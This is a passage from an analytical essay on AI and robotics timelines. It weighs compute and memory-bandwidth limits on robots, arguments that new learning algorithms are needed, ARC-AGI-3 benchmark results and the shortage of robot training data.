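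No publicly documented run has come close enough to the threshold to test it. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 400,000 Blackwell chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Communication causes problems at much smaller scales, however. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open model much smaller than those of the leading companies, on a Swiss supercomputer. Once the software was working correctly, communication between the chips became the main bottleneck. The engineers eased it by combining many small exchanges of data into fewer large ones. Their experience shows that utilisation depends on a lot of engineering work, but it doesn't help to locate the fundamental limit.

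Even the pessimistic threshold has little effect on the rough forecast of 2031 for transformative AI. That forecast used a round 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, but 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for three months would perform about 3 × 10²⁶, which would bring the date forward by about half a year. If runs grow 3.6-fold a year from the higher figure, they reach the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ in mid-2028. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that beyond it, utilisation typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Useful compute would then grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, delaying the date by roughly half a year. Money is likely to run out first, since they calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

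### Computing on board a robot

A data centre can keep a chip busy by serving hundreds of users at once, but a robot working alone has only one stream of camera images to process. It also has to respond quickly, for example to catch a glass sliding off a table. Its computer runs on a battery, so manufacturers choose low-power memory, which is slower than the memory in data centres.

Most current robot models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Each time the model runs, the chip has to read the parameters from memory at least once, so

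passes per second ≤ memory bandwidth / model size in bytes.

Nvidia specifies a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for Jetson Thor, its current computer for robots. The table gives the bound for Thor, for a desktop graphics card and for a data-centre chip.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Passes per second, 7 GB model | Passes per second, 70 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 273 GB/s | 39 | 4 |
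| RTX 4090 (desktop) | 1 TB/s | 143 | Too large for its memory |
| B100 (data centre) | 8 TB/s | 1,143 | 114 |

Some robot models take several passes to produce one action. OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, represents each action as seven tokens and generates each token in a separate pass. At one byte per parameter, Thor could produce at most five or six OpenVLA actions a second.

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates that a smaller model, Physical Intelligence's π0, can run 19 times a second on Thor. π0 has about 3 billion parameters for images and language, which the chip reads once per run. It has another 0.3 billion for movement, which the chip reads ten times because the model refines its prediction in ten steps. At two bytes per parameter, the chip reads about 12 GB per run, so memory bandwidth limits π0 to about 22 runs a second, close to the paper's estimate. The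 paper also finds that memory bandwidth limits movement prediction on every chip it considers, and that on Thor it limits the image and language parts too.

Real software can be much slower. Physical Intelligence reported in 2024 that π0 took 73 milliseconds per run on an RTX 4090, or about 14 runs a second, although that card has nearly four times Thor's bandwidth. Speeding up one part of the model may not help much. On another desktop card, according to *vla.cpp*, processing images takes 21% of π0's run time, combining them with the instruction takes 54%, and predicting movements takes 25%. Even if predicting movements took no time, the model would run only a third faster.

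### Ways round the limit

A robot can use a large model for slow decisions and a small one for fast movements. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, announced such a system, called Helix, in February 2025. A model with seven billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a summary to a model with 80 million parameters, which controls the upper body 200 times a second. At two bytes per parameter, the large model needs up to 126 GB/s of memory bandwidth and the small one needs 32 GB/s. Running the large model 200 times a second would need 2,800 GB/s, about ten times what Thor provides.

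The drawback is that the small model has to deal alone with anything that happens between two updates. It can probably handle a box slipping slightly in the robot's grip, but it may not be enough when a pipe turns out to be under pressure, because the robot then has to understand what is happening before it can choose a safe movement.

Another method is to have the model predict a chunk of several commands at once. If a model runs four times a second and the motors need 50 commands a second, each run has to supply at least 13 commands. A simple program carries out one chunk and then computes the next, so the robot pauses between them. If it computes the next chunk during the movement, the new chunk may not fit the old one, and the robot jerks. Physical Intelligence's real-time chunking (2025) avoids both problems. It fixes the commands that the robot will carry out before the computation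 finishes, and the model fills in the rest so that the movement continues smoothly. Even with 200 milliseconds of added delay, robots in the company's tests could still do precise tasks such as lighting a match.

Action chunks make a robot's movements smoother but don't shorten its reaction time. A model that takes a quarter of a second per run can't react to a dropped screwdriver until it has fallen about 30 centimetres. People take about as long to react to something unexpected, so this delay doesn't rule out most manual work. But people also have much faster reflexes for adjusting their grip, and a robot would need a small, fast controller to do the same.

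The robot can also send its camera images to a larger computer elsewhere. A B100 takes about 9 milliseconds to read a 70 GB model, while Thor takes 256. If the network adds 50 milliseconds, the remote computer returns a result in 59 milliseconds at best, more than four times as fast as Thor. But Thor reads a 7 GB model in only 26 milliseconds, so using the remote computer would be slower. Remote inference suits large models, and one data-centre chip can serve many robots at once, using each parameter it reads for all of them. But a robot holding a patient can't simply stop when the connection fails, so it still needs an on-board model good enough to finish the movement safely.

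The strongest memory-bandwidth argument for a long timeline assumes that robots have to do all their computing on board. Nvidia's robot computers took seven years to double the 137 GB/s bandwidth of the 2018 Jetson AGX Xavier. At that rate, they would take another 34 years to reach the 8 TB/s of a B100. This is a reasonable concern for work in mines, on farms or in disaster areas, where connections are poor.

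However, the slow growth of memory bandwidth on robots is partly a choice. A manufacturer could put faster memory in a robot and accept a higher price and shorter battery life, and would probably do so if the robot could then do a plumber's job. Speed also varies greatly between model designs. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) found that the same workstation chip ran one robot model at 10 hertz and another at 84. Researchers can already connect a laboratory robot to data-centre chips over a short cable, which removes most of the limit. This hasn't produced a general-purpose robot, so slow on-board memory can't be the main obstacle today.

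## The argument that a new learning algorithm is needed

If neither processing power nor memory prevents a laboratory robot from learning a plumber's job, the obstacle may be its learning algorithm. Researchers who call for a new algorithm usually want it to provide one of four abilities: learning continually, learning from few examples, predicting the results of actions, or choosing what to explore. The evidence that current systems lack these abilities is much stronger for some than for others.

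Continual learning is the clearest gap. Developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so anything it learns during use has to fit into its context, the text and images it processes to produce an answer. If a model spends an afternoon working out why a pump leaks, it will have lost what it learned by the next day unless a program saves notes and puts them back into the context. Developers do train their models further, but usually weeks or months later.

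The evidence on learning from few examples is more mixed, because training needs enormous amounts of data but a trained model may not. In *Will scaling work?*, an imagined debate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023), a sceptic describes a model trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input. The model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Yet a language model can often learn a made-up code from three examples in its context.

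Before turning the wrench, a plumber can predict that a corroded pipe may crack. Language models have learned to make many such predictions from written descriptions, but people write down little of what they know how to do with their hands. Many robot models copy movements from demonstrations without predicting their effects.

Exploration means deciding what is worth finding out. An engineer looking for a leak closes a particular valve because the result will rule out half the possible causes. In ordinary training, people choose the examples and tasks, so a model gets little practice at making such choices.

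### Learning quickly without forgetting

Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain at Boston University, has criticised the standard training method since the 1980s. His goal is "autonomous adaptive intelligence", roughly a machine that learns by itself in a changing world. In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020), he says that such a machine has to solve the "stability-plasticity dilemma" of learning quickly without losing what it already knows.

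Deep learning, which trains the many-layered networks behind nearly all current AI, doesn't solve this dilemma. Every input uses the same parameters, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil others. Developers therefore train in small steps, but a network can still suddenly lose part of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A robot that practised on copper pipes and then only on plastic ones might lose its skill with copper. In *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* (2019), Grossberg says the problem is especially acute for a robot that has to keep learning as it moves through unfamiliar places.

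One well-known remedy, by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, protects the parameters that matter most for an old task. While the network learns a new task, training minimises

error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on that parameter. λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. Grossberg objects that estimating F takes separate calculations over many past examples, and that someone outside the network has to choose λ. He compares such remedies to the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system.

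His own alternative, Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART), dates from 1976. In a simple version, the network sorts inputs into categories and stores the features it expects in each. It finds the category that fits a new input best and checks whether

|I ∧ w| / |I| ≥ ρ,

where I is the input's features, w is the category's stored features, I ∧ w is what they have in common, and ρ is a threshold called vigilance. Suppose an input has ten features and the category contains seven of them, a match of 0.7. If ρ is 0.6, the network adjusts that category to fit the input. If ρ is 0.8, it leaves the category alone and tries others, creating a new one if none fits. A poor match therefore can't overwrite an old memory. In *A Canonical Laminar Neocortical Circuit* (2021), Grossberg cites mathematical proofs that ART networks keep their memories stable.

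Grossberg is right about forgetting, but he hasn't shown that ART can replace deep learning. The successes he lists, such as interpreting satellite images and retrieving designs at Boeing, are mostly classification tasks. A skill such as soldering is harder to keep in a separate category, because it shares so much with other skills. ART has been available for fifty years, and nobody has used it to build anything comparable to current language models, while deep learning has improved greatly despite the flaws he describes.

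In the more recent *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all its parameters, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. It fell by only 11% when they updated just the memory slots most specific to the new facts, and the model learned those facts equally well. Remembering facts is easier than keeping a physical skill, but the result shows that researchers can greatly reduce forgetting without giving up deep learning.

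### How much experience a machine needs

One sceptic puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000, mainly because machines learn slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised StarCraft for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. Some leading players also suspect that opponents who met AlphaStar repeatedly found its weaknesses, which it couldn't correct during play. The sceptic thinks that most jobs change as those opponents' play did, and that developers can't make up for slow learning with more data because the data often don't exist; there may be no video of anyone using an obscure factory tool, for example.

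The factor of 2,500 is a poor guide to current systems. AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, while a new human player has already spent years learning to see, plan and play other games. Current models, like human players, start a new task after broad training.

The same sceptic asked in late 2025 why language models had never produced a correct and novel scientific idea. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, by July 2026. This counts against the claim that language models can't go beyond their training data.

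Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about physical work, because a model can practise mathematics on millions of problems with answers that a computer can check. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of AI, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models can automate a field if they already have the background knowledge and something can check their answers exactly. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but a repaired joint may still leak next winter, so nobody can check the repair as exactly.

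Patel's imaginary sceptic argues that models learn less efficiently than people. A child who learns that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, whereas an idea has to appear many times in a model's training before the model uses it consistently. In 2023 Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right.

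By 2025, the lack of continual learning had become Patel's main reason for doubting that AGI was close. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who also ran Tesla's AI work, told Patel in October 2025 that AI agents still lacked continual learning, among other things, and that fixing the problems would take about a decade. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

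Patel and Karpathy are often quoted in support of long timelines, but both expected the missing ability to arrive within about ten years. Their argument also applies to office work, so physical automation could take longer, but a forecast of forty years requires further arguments to account for the other thirty.

### Predicting the results of actions

Yann LeCun thinks that the main thing missing is a "world model", a part of the system that predicts what will happen if it acts in a certain way. In 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he proposed an architecture built around one. A perception module turns camera images into a compact description of the current state, s. The world model P predicts the state that would follow from an action a:

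sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ).

A cost module scores how undesirable each predicted state is, and an actor module searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. The system can therefore reject a bad plan without carrying it out. A short-term memory stores past and predicted states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for each task.

LeCun wants the world model to predict the compact description rather than every pixel of the next image. A robot about to bend a pipe needs to predict whether the pipe will kink, but not how light will reflect off it. A system that tried to predict the reflections too would waste most of its computation on details that don't affect the plan.

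LeCun's disagreement with the AI companies is narrower than Grossberg's. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but won't be a language model. His view is plausible for physical work, since a robot has to choose among movements whose results nobody has described in words. But LeCun would also have to show that a language model can't acquire a good enough world model of its own, and recent results make that harder to show.

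### Tests designed to expose the gap

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Chollet made every puzzle different so that memorised answers wouldn't help.

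Models trained only to predict text still do badly on these puzzles at any size, but models that reason at length before they answer do very well. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July 2026. The critics of pure scaling were therefore right that something was missing, and OpenAI supplied it with its first reasoning models in late 2024, about five years after Chollet published the test.

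ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, tests exploration and prediction more directly. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid, with at most seven kinds of action. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation had said in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that success on the benchmark would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory.

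The score for each level a system completes depends on how many actions it takes, a, compared with a typical successful human player, h:

score = (h/a)².

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The best models scored almost nothing at first, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports an even lower score for Opus 4.7 than for its predecessor. The table shows how quickly scores then rose.

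| Model, 2026 | Games | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Private | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Private | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Private | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | 7.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Private | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 62.7% is the fairest figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the set-up is the same for all of them. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would get about the same score, so it doesn't mean that Astra is 63% as good as a person. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier.

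The last column shows how much memory matters. OpenAI found that the standard test software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest actions once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records (compaction), the score nearly tripled and the model produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself, on the public games, but the foundation later found a similar effect with Astra on the private ones.

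ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Astra kept its earlier reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation acknowledges that it had expected even an AI that solved the games to need far more exploration than a person, a hypothesis that proved wrong within six months of the test's release.

Astra's notes are also evidence against a strong version of LeCun's view. The model described each game as a set of rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan several moves ahead. In another set-up, where it could write and run code, it wrote a program that modelled the guards patrolling a maze and another that checked its predictions against what happened. At least in these games, a language model can build a world model without a special architecture. LeCun could reply that wet plaster and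 worn threads don't follow exact rules the way guards on a grid do.

### How far the ARC results go

Critics quickly questioned the 99.9% score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warned that the record depended on heavy prompt optimisation. News reports also compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison. But the extra software in Astra's set-up only preserved and condensed what Astra had worked out. It contained no advice about the games, and Astra's 62.7% without it is still far above any score from the spring.

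Practice on similar games is a more serious worry. A developer can generate millions of puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions that pass a check. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in the grid by the right colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, so this kind of practice should help less. But outsiders can't check what Astra practised on, or whether OpenAI changed its training method in some important way.

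Neither worry changes the result's implications for timelines. Either Astra needed no new method, in which case exploration wasn't missing in the way critics thought, or it needed one and OpenAI found it within months.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test lasting learning. Astra learns a game while playing it, but its parameters don't change. The score doesn't show whether the fiftieth game would go better because of the first 49, or whether Astra could still play a game a month later without its notes. The games also have fixed rules, wait for the player to move, and let the player undo a move, whereas a robot can't undo pulling on the wrong pipe.

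Running Astra on the 55 private games cost roughly $300 to $900 per game, depending on the set-up and settings, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted. Astra needed less experience than people but far more money for computing. This could be a good trade for robots doing physical work, because their mistakes can be expensive and slow to repair, while computing keeps getting cheaper.

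### Substitutes for continual learning

The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% is the best evidence that context can substitute for learning, at least for the length of a game. For longer periods, a robot could save notes. For example, a maintenance robot could record in a text file that the basement valve sticks, without changing its parameters.

Patel's saxophone example is a good reply to the suggestion that written notes are enough. Notes work for facts, but a musician couldn't write down everything she has learned to do with her lips. The ARC results give this some support. The standard set-up let Astra carry forward notes it chose, but it still did much worse than when it could keep its full reasoning. If notes leave out that much over one short game, they will probably leave out more over a year of plastering.

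A developer can also train the model briefly on the task at hand, which changes its parameters. This method, called test-time training, helped a system reach 53.5% on the first ARC-AGI test in the 2024 ARC Prize competition, compared with about 20% for the winner of the 2020 contest. In 2025, a team from Nvidia used it with a small, four-billion-parameter model to win with 24% on the harder second test. These results show that a network can learn something useful from a handful of examples. But to avoid the problem of forgetting, the developer has to restore the original parameters after each task, which erases what the network learned.

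Retraining a shared model is the most promising way for robots to make up for slow learning. Suppose a robot needs 2,500 times as much practice as an apprentice who trains for three years. One robot would need 7,500 years, but 10,000 robots that pooled their experience would need only nine months. All of them would then have the skill, whereas each new human apprentice has to start from scratch. Slow learning is therefore much less of an obstacle to a company with a large fleet than the comparison with one StarCraft player suggests.

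But pooling helps only when many robots meet the same problem. It would work well for hanging doors but badly for a heating system that exists in only three buildings. Critics also point out that retraining is very different from how people learn. A person who takes over an unfamiliar workshop watches, asks and tries things, without first collecting thousands of recordings from other workshops. If a developer has to run a data-collection project for every trade and unusual machine, automation will spread one job at a time, and the rarest jobs may never be worth the expense. Retraining may therefore be enough to automate most of the common physical work, but not all physical work.

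### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

Even if these substitutes fail, a missing algorithm implies a long timeline only if it will take a long time to find. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. His numbers fit the formula

chance of waiting more than s further years = t / (t + s).

The transformer appeared nine years ago. The formula gives a 25% chance that the next idea of that size arrives within three years and a 50% chance that it arrives within nine. For an idea as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, those waits are about five and sixteen years. The table adds two other possible starting points from his list of discoveries, and the chance of waiting more than forty years.

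| Latest idea of comparable size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance of more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 5% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 18% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 29% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 60% |

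Alexander uses the two middle rows to show that needing a new paradigm doesn't rule out AGI by about 2030. He is right, but the same formula also gives a substantial chance of a very long wait. The forecast depends heavily on how large the missing idea is. Alexander doubts that AGI will require something as fundamental as multi-layer networks, because the brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. Someone who agrees with Grossberg that researchers should abandon the current training method could choose the bottom row, where a forty-year forecast looks quite ordinary.

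He gives two reasons to expect a shorter wait than the formula suggests. The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and AI systems may soon add to it. He also thinks a new idea would now spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up to large training runs. They now have the data centres. If language models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried out ideas they already had.

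"A few months" seems far too optimistic. Some of the ideas companies already have, including ART, are decades old, and nobody has made them work at this scale. Some good ideas only start to help in large models, so companies would also have to run expensive tests at that size. People who doubt that language models will reach AGI add that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's learning method for generations without finding it.

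However, earlier researchers couldn't test their ideas at anything like the brain's scale. At two or three dollars an hour for a current chip, the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs by age 32 would cost one to two million dollars, which many companies and some university groups can afford. The long search in neuroscience is therefore weaker evidence about the next twenty years than it looks.

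### What would count against the claim

People who claim that current learning algorithms are missing something can easily protect that claim by renaming the missing thing after every success. The ARC Prize Foundation avoided this by publishing a test that it expected to expose the gap, then reporting that it had been wrong. Sceptics about automating physical work could do the same.

Researchers could test continual learning by giving a robot six months of varied repair work, then comparing it on the same unfamiliar jobs with a fresh copy of the same model and a human apprentice with six months' experience. If the experienced robot needed no more attempts than the apprentice and still did its earlier jobs as well as before, lack of continual learning would no longer be a good reason to expect a long timeline, regardless of whether the developers had used notes, retraining or a new algorithm.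 If the robot did no better than the fresh copy, or gained new skills only by losing old ones, the sceptics would have much stronger evidence than they have now.

The other abilities need less time to test. An examiner could ask a robot what will happen when it loosens a particular joint, and then let it try. To test exploration, the examiner could hide a fault in a pump and count how many checks the robot makes before it finds the cause. The tests would have to use pumps and buildings that the developer hadn't seen, because otherwise practice on similar cases could explain a good result. A bad result would be harder to interpret, because a robot that can't feel a screw thread binding may fail even if it learns well.

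## Whether compute, data or touch limits robot learning

A plumber learns what a screw thread feels like when it binds by turning thousands of screws. Robots learn mostly from recordings of people's movements, which usually contain camera images and positions but very little about touch. Many roboticists think a shortage of good recordings holds robots back more than a shortage of compute does.

### How developers train a robot model

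A robot foundation model learns from broad data first, then from data on a particular robot and task. Most developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web to recognise a wrench and interpret "tighten the nut". This model can't move a robot arm, so they add a part that produces motor commands and train the combined model on recordings of movement.

Traditionally, people make these recordings by teleoperation, steering a robot remotely through a task. As Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains, each training example combines what the robot's cameras and joint sensors registered at one moment with the movement the person made next. The model predicts that movement, and training reduces

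error = ‖a* − â‖²,

where a* is the recorded movement and â the predicted one. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. It has an awkward weakness. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight into the cup. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, therefore also measures whether a model commits to one of the recorded ways of doing a task.

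Xiaomi-Robotics-1, released in July (Xiaomi, 2026), shows the later steps. Xiaomi first trained it on 100,000 hours of movement that people recorded with handheld grippers in more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops and industrial sites. That was too much to label by hand, so another AI model described what changed in each short clip, and the robot model learned to produce movements that bring about a described change. Xiaomi then added robot data, including 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes, so that the model could control a robot arm and follow instructions. The model needs some more hours of demonstrations to learn a new job, such as refilling a printer.

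Some developers train their models differently. Dyna Robotics (2026), for example, trains on first-person video of people and has its model predict the next video frame as well as the next movement. The model therefore has to learn what its actions will do, an ability close to the world model that LeCun considers missing.

### The compute that robot developers leave unused

Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation (handling objects) typically use about 1% of the training compute of the largest models in other fields. As of mid-2025, when its data end, some of the best-known robot models used an even smaller share.

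| Robot model | Date | Training FLOP | Frontier model compared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.7% |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.012% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.12% |

PaLM-SayCan reached 100% because it used PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, to choose among movements the robot had already learned. Epoch AI's totals evidently include the compute used to train the language model, so learning to move took less than they suggest. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 used about as much compute as RT-2 had two years earlier, while the compute used in the largest frontier runs grew more than twentyfold.

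Robot models have become larger since then. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) reports on one with about 15 times as many parameters as π0. But training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 0.1% of Grok 4's training compute.

Lack of money doesn't explain the difference. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, the compute for GR00T-N1.5 cost about a million dollars, and investors have put far more than that into robot companies. Google DeepMind trains frontier language models and also builds robot models, the newest of which controls a robot "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). If a hundred times more compute were enough to train a robot plumber on existing recordings, a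 company like that would probably have used it.

Epoch AI concludes that compute doesn't seem to be what blocks progress. That is well supported for the present, although slow on-board memory also gives developers a reason to keep their models small. But Generalist AI's tests already show compute starting to matter more as data grow. As the company trained on more of its recordings, models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with seven billion continued to improve. A developer with much more data will therefore need larger models and more compute.

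### What more data has achieved

Before 2025, most evidence that robots improve predictably with scale came from small experiments. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) examined 327 papers and found that 13% included some test of scale. It fitted a separate power law to each series of results and concluded that robots' success improves with data, model size and compute, and faster than language models' performance does.

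Those fits are weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Sartor and Thompson accepted series with as few as three measurements. A power law with an added constant has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass through three rising points even if the real relationship is different. Only one of the papers tested compute. Researchers are also more likely to publish a series in which extra data helped.

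One experiment they describe, by Lin and colleagues, suggests which data matter. Varying the objects and places in the recordings helped more than repeating demonstrations in the same setting. The exponents ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so ten times as many objects or places would cut the error by 64% to 86%. Ten times as much text cuts a language model's error by about 16%. (The two errors measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

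Companies have since tested scale with far more data. Generalist AI trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of manipulation and then adapted it to 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining data reduced the prediction error on every set, roughly following a power law, and also raised success on real robots in blind comparisons. These results are hard to reconcile with the company's announcement that robotics is "no longer limited by data". If adding data still reduces the error, data are still a limit, even if the company can now buy more. The best results also required over 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

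Xiaomi's experiments separate the effects of data and compute more clearly. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that extra data helped much more than extra compute, and raised success in unfamiliar places from about 25% to 75%. When Xiaomi trained the model on only a small part of its data, longer training eventually made it worse. This would be expected if the model had learned all it could from those recordings and was starting to memorise them.

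Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, describes a successor to GEN-0 trained on over half a million hours of data. Its average success rate on tasks the company chose was 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0, but the company also improved its methods, so the gain can't be attributed to data alone. Dyna Robotics reports that additional pretraining video alone raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. All these figures come from companies selling the models.

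More data may also supply abilities that critics say require a new algorithm. Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026) reports that Generalist AI's August model can copy a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks such as opening a zip, and 83% after brief training on a few minutes of data. Generalist AI says it didn't train the model specifically to copy tasks this way. The tasks last only seconds and the model's memory holds at most 30 seconds, so the result is far from learning a trade. But learning from few examples was one of the four abilities said to require a new algorithm, and a limited form of it seems to have come from training on more recordings.

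### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he cites would take about one year to view. At that rate of collection, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to gather as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on.

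The first number is easy to reproduce, since fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take 86,000 years to read without a break at 250 words a minute. But the gap depends on which language model the robot has to match. According to Potter, GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or about 1,700 years of reading. GPT-3 was already useful for some writing, so the first useful general robot might need only one-sixtieth of the data Goldberg assumes. It might also need more, since nobody has established that an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects teach the same amount.

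The second number is out of date. Even in 2025, Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had 22 years of robot data, although it came from sorting parcels. GEN-0's 270,000 hours are 31 years of continuous recording, and GEN-1's half a million hours are 57. Dyna's million hours of video are 114 years. (The company says 170, because it counts only waking hours.)

The table starts from GEN-1's 57 years and shows how long it would take to reach each target.

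| Pace of collection | To 1,700 years (GPT-3) | To 100,000 years (Goldberg) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours a week, constant | 28 years | 1,700 years |
| Doubling every year | 5 years | 11 years |
| Quadrupling every year | 2.5 years | 5 years |

Generalist AI's pace has been closer to the first row than its announcements suggest. It had 270,000 hours of data in November 2025 and was adding 10,000 a week. At that rate, it would have had roughly the half a million hours it reported five months later. A proponent of long timelines could fairly point out that this growth is linear rather than exponential.

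However, the pace depends more on money than on any technical limit. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. Paying people $20 an hour to wear recording devices for that long would cost $17.5 billion, less than half of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. It would take about 440,000 full-time workers one year. Equipment and unusable recordings would add to the cost, and few employers would welcome the cameras. But a company confident of getting a general-purpose robot in return could close Goldberg's gap within a few years, so his number doesn't imply a wait of decades. There is no good evidence, though, that the data would be enough.

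Robot developers could also no longer ignore compute if they trained on that much data. Suppose each second of recording becomes 100 tokens and the model has 50 billion parameters. Training then takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. With ten times as many tokens per second and ten times as many parameters, it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times as much as Grok 4. If the largest training runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, they will reach that size in late 2027. Most robot companies couldn't afford such a run, but the compute shortage would last years at most.

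### Where more recordings could come from

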